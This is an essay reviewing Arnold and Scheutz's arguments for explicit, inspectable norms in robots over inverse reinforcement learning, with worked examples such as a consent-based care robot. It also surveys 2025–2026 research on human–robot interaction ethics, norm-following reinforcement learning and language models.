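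In the paper, Arnold and Scheutz discuss everyday norm violations mostly by asking questions. After the home scenario, they ask when a robot's action would violate norms of intimacy, family bonds, consent or dignity. They also mention the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a robot dutifully looks after an elderly man without knowing which of society's norms it might violate as his willing companion. They do not define a norm, explain how a robot would recognise one or say what it should do when two conflict. In other papers, they propose explicit norms as their answer to those problems.

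They add that a robot might "wear away" at people's usual ways of establishing good relationships. This may be the paper's most useful idea, because it describes a harm that could occur without any single violation. Offering an upset child a game is harmless on any given day, but after a year of it the child may have stopped turning to the parent. An engineer who checked each action against the robot's norms would find nothing wrong, unless one of the norms covered the family's relationships over time.

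Arnold and Scheutz invented the scenarios and report no experiment, so the paper cannot show how common such problems are. Later research gives better support for their view that relationships matter. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Over 80% of the posts involved an identifiable relationship, such as one with a mother or a manager. A separate survey of 510 people, chosen to match the US population, produced a similar mix of dilemmas (correlation .73).

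Yudkin and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into 29 types, several of which apply to the senior centre, including concealing information, divulging a secret and reporting someone to an authority. Divulging a secret was among the types forum users judged most harshly. Dilemmas about reporting someone were more common between people who were not close. The senior-centre robot is hard to place in this pattern because the resident treats it as a close companion while the staff expect it to report problems. None of these findings concerns robots, and people might not hold a robot to the standards they apply to a friend.

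### Research in 2025 and 2026

Many of the concerns in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* are now standard topics in HRI. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 papers on social robots in healthcare, education and homes, and revised their findings with six experts on ethics and technology. They arrived at 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Under connectedness, for example, they list the possibility that a robot will bring people together and the risk that it will replace human company. They excluded trolley-type dilemmas as outside their scope, and only three of the 43 papers carry that label. *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* is not one of the 43, so the overlap is not evidence of its influence.

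Abbo and colleagues turned the list into the HRI Value Compass, a website that asks researchers questions about a robot they are planning. Twenty researchers tested it. On average they agreed that it made them think about parts of a scenario they had not considered (4.1 out of 5), but they were lukewarm about using it in their own studies (2.9). The tool could help a designer notice that the senior-centre robot raises questions of privacy, attachment and wellbeing. The designer would still have to choose between these values, which Abbo and colleagues acknowledge can conflict. They also say that a lack of long-term studies leaves many ethical questions unanswered, eight years after Arnold and Scheutz asked for such studies.

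For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), researchers moved out of the laboratory and put a coffee-making robot in a public place, where they observed how 49 people responded to its errors. People reacted in varied ways, particularly in groups, and volunteered information about what was happening, but their reactions were "noisy". Arnold and Scheutz wanted this kind of setting, although mistakes in making coffee raise few ethical questions.

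Researchers have continued to run dilemma experiments. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) asked participants about cars that sacrifice a pedestrian or the driver. Participants preferred to leave such decisions to human drivers. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* describes a study that gave preschoolers a road-accident dilemma involving humans and robots. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, includes a complaint much like Arnold and Scheutz's that most evidence comes from one-off laboratory encounters with a single dilemma.

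In *When I Choose for You* (2025), Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska had 20 participants respond to 42 dilemmas on behalf of a person sitting next to them. In one, a terminally ill patient asks whether their condition is improving, and the participant must choose between telling the truth and lying. A nurse might first ask how much the patient wants to know, but the experiment allows only two answers. Participants chose the rule-based answer more often in dilemmas about personal relationships than in those about truth and compassion (p = .037), but the evidence is tentative because the sample was so small. Wiedemann and colleagues have not yet made the planned comparison with robots. The European Union project VALAWAI supported both this study and the Value Compass.

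Other researchers have started testing robots on household norms. Zhang et al. (2026), in *WSM-Aware HRI*, describe a robot that enters a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign. The robot has navigated successfully but violated a privacy norm, so they want it to tell the user about the sign instead of entering.

*LUDIUS* (2026) is a benchmark built from scenes like this. In one episode, Nadia, who is in a wheelchair and feels shaky and dizzy, asks for something sweet. The robot passes if Nadia ends up holding an apple or a croissant and her daughter has heard the robot and come. In another, Arthur is about to wash with the guest towel, and the robot has to tell him that it is the guest towel without being asked. These scenes are much closer to Arnold and Scheutz's scenarios than a runaway train is, but each has a fixed condition for passing. The robot has to bring Nadia something sweet, whereas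 sugary food is part of the dispute in the senior centre scenario.

People also disagree about everyday moral cases. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 conflicts from the same Reddit forum. They chose many conflicts that had divided its users, so the collection does not show how common such disagreement is. They then asked 2,159 participants to judge two conflicts each. After seeing what percentage of forum users took each side, but none of their arguments, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Some became more confident instead. If the senior centre polled its residents about whether the robot should keep the secret, they might well be divided, and some might change their minds on seeing the result.

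## Norms as the basis of accountability, 2017 to 2026

Arnold and Scheutz developed their case for explicit norms with Daniel Kasenberg, a student Scheutz advised. They were responding to a proposal by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark that machines could learn human values through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to maximise the numerical reward it receives over time. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the program watches someone act and infers the reward function that the behaviour seems to maximise. Kasenberg (2017), in the blog post *AI Ethics*, explains that IRL is appealing because nobody has to write down every social convention, and because a robot that has worked out what people are trying to achieve can pursue it in situations where it has never seen them act.

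### What a reward leaves out

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, reply that people judge an action by the agent's intentions and reasons, by the norms that apply, and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Their example is a woman opening a fire hydrant. She might want to put out a fire or cool down children in a heatwave, and in a drought either aim could conflict with emergency water restrictions. A neighbour who saw only the act could not tell whether she was right to do it.

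Different behaviour can also serve the same norm. One person responds to someone in pain by calling a nurse, and another by holding their hand. A robot that learned only from the movements might treat these two responses as contradictory.

A reward function is also hard to question. Suppose a robot has learned to stand in queues and a customer asks why it is standing in one. It might be waiting for a ticket or explaining how a queue works to someone trying to push in. The learned numbers give queuing a high reward but include neither reason, and a customer who objects has no rule to point to and correct.

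Arnold and colleagues add that an IRL learner will copy bad behaviour. They imagine an agent in a shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught shoplifting is 100. Buying it yields 30, and stealing it yields 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so stealing is the better choice for the agent whenever that chance is below 30%. An IRL learner that watched such an agent would learn to steal. They acknowledge that any method of learning from observation has this problem, but think it is harder to fix when the learner has no explicit rule that someone could correct in conversation.

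Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, later explained that a norm differs from a common habit because people demand that others follow it. A robot watching a café would often see people queue for coffee and put milk in it, but only queuing is a norm. Nobody demands that others add milk, so doing so is only a common preference.

Like *Feats without Heroes*, the 2017 paper recommends a hybrid in which the robot uses reinforcement learning to choose among the actions that best satisfy its explicit norms. The robot could learn these norms from instructions or from behaviour, so engineers would not have to write them all by hand.

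### The care robot

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the latest action and the states just before and after it. The best action then depends only on the current state, whatever happened earlier. Kasenberg's counterexample is rent, which a tenant owes only if they have not already paid it this month.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, built a test of this point around consent. A robot looks after an ailing person, who occasionally signals that they want care or no longer want it. The robot must give care while the last signal was consent, and withhold it while the last signal was a withdrawal. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the rule is:

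G((consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn)) ∧ (consentWithdrawn → ((¬X careGiven) U consentGiven)))

G means "now and at every later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The X is there because careGiven records what the robot did one step earlier. A short run might look like this:

| Step | Signal | Care given at previous step? | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | consent | no | give care |
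| 2 | none | yes | give care |
| 3 | none | yes | give care |
| 4 | withdrawal | yes | withhold care |
| 5 | none | no | withhold care |
| 6 | consent | no | give care |

The person is silent at both step 3 and step 5, but the correct actions differ. Kasenberg and colleagues conclude that IRL will fail because the robot needs information about the past that its current state does not contain.

They ran 500 trials. In each, a planner that already had the rule produced 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and each signal had a 0.1 probability of arriving at any step. The IRL agent inferred a reward function from these demonstrations and then acted on it for another 30 runs of 30 steps. In every trial it did the wrong thing on between 30% and 70% of steps, about as often as a robot choosing by coin toss would.

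### What the robot's state already records

The example does not support the conclusion, because the state includes whether the robot has just given care. A robot that obeys any signal it receives and otherwise repeats its last action gets every row of the table right. As long as it has obeyed so far, its last action shows what the person last asked for, so it needs no further memory. Before the first signal, the rule requires nothing.

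The IRL agent probably failed for a different reason. There are six possible states, and Kasenberg and colleagues gave the algorithm one feature for each, which suggests that it could attach rewards only to states. But in this simulation the next state depends only on the robot's action and chance: the action determines careGiven, and the signals arrive at random. If Q is the total reward the robot can expect after an action, V is the value of the next state and γ is the discount on future rewards, then

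Q(s, care) − Q(s, no care) = γ(E[V | care] − E[V | no care]).

The current state s does not appear on the right-hand side, so if rewards depend only on states, the robot must prefer care in every state, prefer no care in every state, or always be indifferent. A robot that always gave care would be wrong about half the time on average, which fits the results.

A reward on pairs of states and actions could teach the rule. The robot could earn one point for obeying a signal, or for repeating its last action when there was no signal, and nothing otherwise. It would maximise its reward by following the rule. The paper's definition of a reward function allows this, although an IRL algorithm might not find that function from the demonstrations.

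The general point about history still holds, and the 2017 paper gives a better example of it, using three abstract states. A concrete version is a robot in a corridor between a ward and a pharmacy. If it came from the ward, it must go on to the pharmacy, and if it came from the pharmacy, to the ward. The corridor looks the same either way. If a robot without memory always turns the same way, it will soon be wrong on every trip. The best it can do is choose at random and be wrong half the time. The care robot would have the same problem if it sometimes had to stop and recharge while the person still wanted care, since its last action would no longer show what the person had asked for.

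An advocate of IRL can answer that designers should add the missing fact, such as the person's current preference, to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know in advance which facts about the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. If designers stored the whole history instead, the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not generalise from what it had seen. This reply is good for a robot that has to learn norms nobody anticipated, but weaker for a care robot, because its designers would surely think of consent.

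The authors also concede that a learner might work out what to remember, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Their objection about memory therefore applies to standard IRL, not to all learning from data. They worry, though, that nobody could interpret what such a learner had learned.

### Inferring a rule instead of a reward

Their alternative is norm inference, in which the program infers an explicit logical rule that the behaviour seems to follow. It looks for a formula φ that is short and makes this difference as negative as possible:

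Viol_φ(observed behaviour) − Viol_φ(random behaviour)

Viol_φ measures how badly the behaviour breaks φ, roughly by counting the steps one would have to delete for the rest to comply. The subtraction rules out empty norms such as "always be somewhere", which scores zero because random behaviour satisfies it as fully as every demonstration does. Once the program has found a formula, it builds a small state machine that records just enough of the past to determine whether the robot is complying.

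Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent rule because they expected the search to be slow. They tested it on a 4×4 grid in which each cell had a random reward and the demonstrator sought only reward and followed no norm. Over 50 trials, a robot following the inferred norms often collected nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. The result suggests that norm inference can work with a demonstrator who has no norms, but it does not show that the method is better than IRL at learning norms that depend on the past, since the grid required no memory and they never tried the two methods on the same problem.

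### A robot that can discuss its rules

The case for explicit norms is stronger when it rests on accountability, which also requires that people can question and correct a system's reasons. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) describe a system that partly meets this requirement in a simulated shop. The robot must leave with everything in the shop, but it must not leave with anything it has not bought, and the second rule has strict priority. The shop sells a watch and a pair of glasses, and the robot can afford only one, so it buys the glasses and leaves.

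Someone can then ask why the robot did not take everything. The program finds the best course of action in which the robot takes both items, and compares the rules this would have broken with those the robot actually broke. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but only by breaking a more important rule. If asked for details, it says that it would have had to leave without paying for the glasses. The person can also add or remove a rule, or ask what the robot would have done under different rules and then put the change into effect.

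This comes close to the verification that Arnold and Scheutz called for in 2016, because the explanation draws on the same rules and planner that produced the action. However, the robot operates in a simple world where the effects of each action are known exactly, and it can interpret only questions phrased in particular ways. In the sample dialogues it also accepts new rules without challenge, so a real shop would need to control who could remove the shoplifting rule.

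### The letter and the spirit of a norm

In 2022 Arnold and Scheutz revised the idea that a robot's norms are wholly inside the robot. They drew on the "extended mind", the philosophical view that a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's thinking. In their account of "extended" norms, some guidance lies in external cues and in what people and machines work out together as they act. The flood-rescue team of 2017 would be an example, since its members might have to settle what a general duty requires on a particular street. This account is more realistic than a finished list of rules, but it makes verification harder, because an engineer could read every norm in the robot's program and still not know what the team would decide.

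A year later, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argued in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a robot can also comply with a norm and miss its point. In one of their scenarios, drawn from a real incident in Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for the light to change at a crossing stopped on the curb cut, the ramp between the road and the pavement, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road. The robot was obeying the norm about waiting for the light, but a considerate pedestrian would have understood that waiting does not justify blocking someone who has no other way through.

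According to Arnold and colleagues, the company promised to change the robot's map so that the robot would no longer block the curb cut. The change would probably prevent a repeat of the incident, but it would not help the robot if it blocked someone in a narrow doorway.

Arnold and Scheutz doubt that more data would solve this. A learner cannot tell whether an action it never sees is forbidden or just a poor choice, or whether an action it does see was obligatory or just the best option available. In their example, a distracted pedestrian steps in front of a truck. An IRL learner that has never seen anyone push a person in such a situation would have no incentive to do so, even though a push would save the pedestrian's life.

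They are also sceptical of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and a program learns to predict which ones they prefer. They ask whether it would take a hundred comparisons, a thousand or more to convey "wait for your turn". The question is fair, but they do not try to answer it with an experiment.

Arnold and Scheutz propose that a robot learn to recognise what kind of situation it is in, which norms apply there, which of them to follow when they conflict, and how best to reach its goal within those limits. For example, it should usually give directions to someone who asks, but not to a robber fleeing a shopping centre. Arnold and Scheutz say that researchers know how to solve only the last of these four problems. They also allow a robot to represent situations and norms as numerical encodings of ordinary language, so they disagree with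 data-driven researchers less than it first appears. They accept learning from data, but want it to produce norms that people can inspect and revise.

### Norm-following systems in 2025

Scheutz has since built a program that learns simple norms from behaviour. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Scheutz and Little tested it in a simulated supermarket whose norms include bans on shoplifting, collisions and blocking the exit. The program watches shoppers who follow the norms. If they always do the same thing in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If they do different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats actions it has not seen as forbidden. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

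One task was to walk to the shopping baskets. After 1,000 demonstrations, the program had found a single obligatory action for 278 of the 349 states where it might have had to choose. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable, even though it lost points for each violation. An IRL program took about 50 hours to recover a reward for reaching the basket quickly, and that reward did not include any norms.

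The comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary learner had no demonstrations to copy. Scheutz and Little leave to future work a comparison with behaviour cloning, which only imitates the demonstrator. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from representing norms and how much from copying good shoppers. The demonstrators were reinforcement learners that had been penalised for violations, so in this case the program extracted its norms from behaviour already learned through rewards.

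The program also has the weakness that Arnold and Scheutz identified in IRL two years earlier. As Scheutz and Little acknowledge, it may class a step to the north as obligatory when it is only the quickest way to the baskets. A second algorithm looks for more general rules by comparing what changes between places that different shoppers visit. From two shopping trips, it inferred that a shopper must get a basket, pick up food, pay and leave. Paying is a norm, but a basket is only a convenience for someone buying one lettuce. Both algorithms also assume that actions always succeed. If a failed action left a robot in a state it had never observed, the robot would class that state as forbidden and be unable to work out how to leave it.

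Other researchers have had some success when people supply the norms. Emery Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan train reinforcement learning agents by penalizing each violation (AIhub, *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper*, 2025). They avoid rewarding compliance because a rule such as "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" is satisfied whenever the crossing is empty, so a car rewarded for compliance might linger on an empty road to collect more points.

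People rank the norms, and the method calculates how large each penalty must be so that an optimal learner breaks the norms as little as possible, with the highest-ranked taking priority. In one test, an agent had to avoid dangerous areas, but a higher-ranked norm required it to reach a market by a deadline. It crossed one dangerous area because it could not otherwise get to the market, but did not cross another that would have brought it more resources. This result supports the hybrid approach and shows that a reward-driven agent can follow a ranking of norms if someone writes the norms down first.

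### Language models

Large language models are a harder case for Arnold and Scheutz than the IRL programs they criticised in 2017. A model reads the conversation before it replies, so it can take account of consent that someone gave or withdrew several messages earlier. It can also discuss norms in ordinary words. If asked about the distracted pedestrian and the truck, a current model would very probably recommend the push. In a 2024 study, Americans rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people, which gives some reason to think that training on large amounts of text captures more of the spirit of norms than Arnold and Scheutz expected.

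A written question, however, already states that a pedestrian is in danger. The delivery robot in Pittsburgh would have had to notice the wheelchair, realise that it was itself in the way and move in time. The 2026 household benchmark with the guest towel is closer to that problem, because the robot has to speak up without being asked.

Scheutz and Little suggest that a robot in an unfamiliar state could use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to judge whether it was breaking a norm and how to recover. This would fill a gap in their method, but the robot would then rely on a judgment that it could not explain using its explicit norms.
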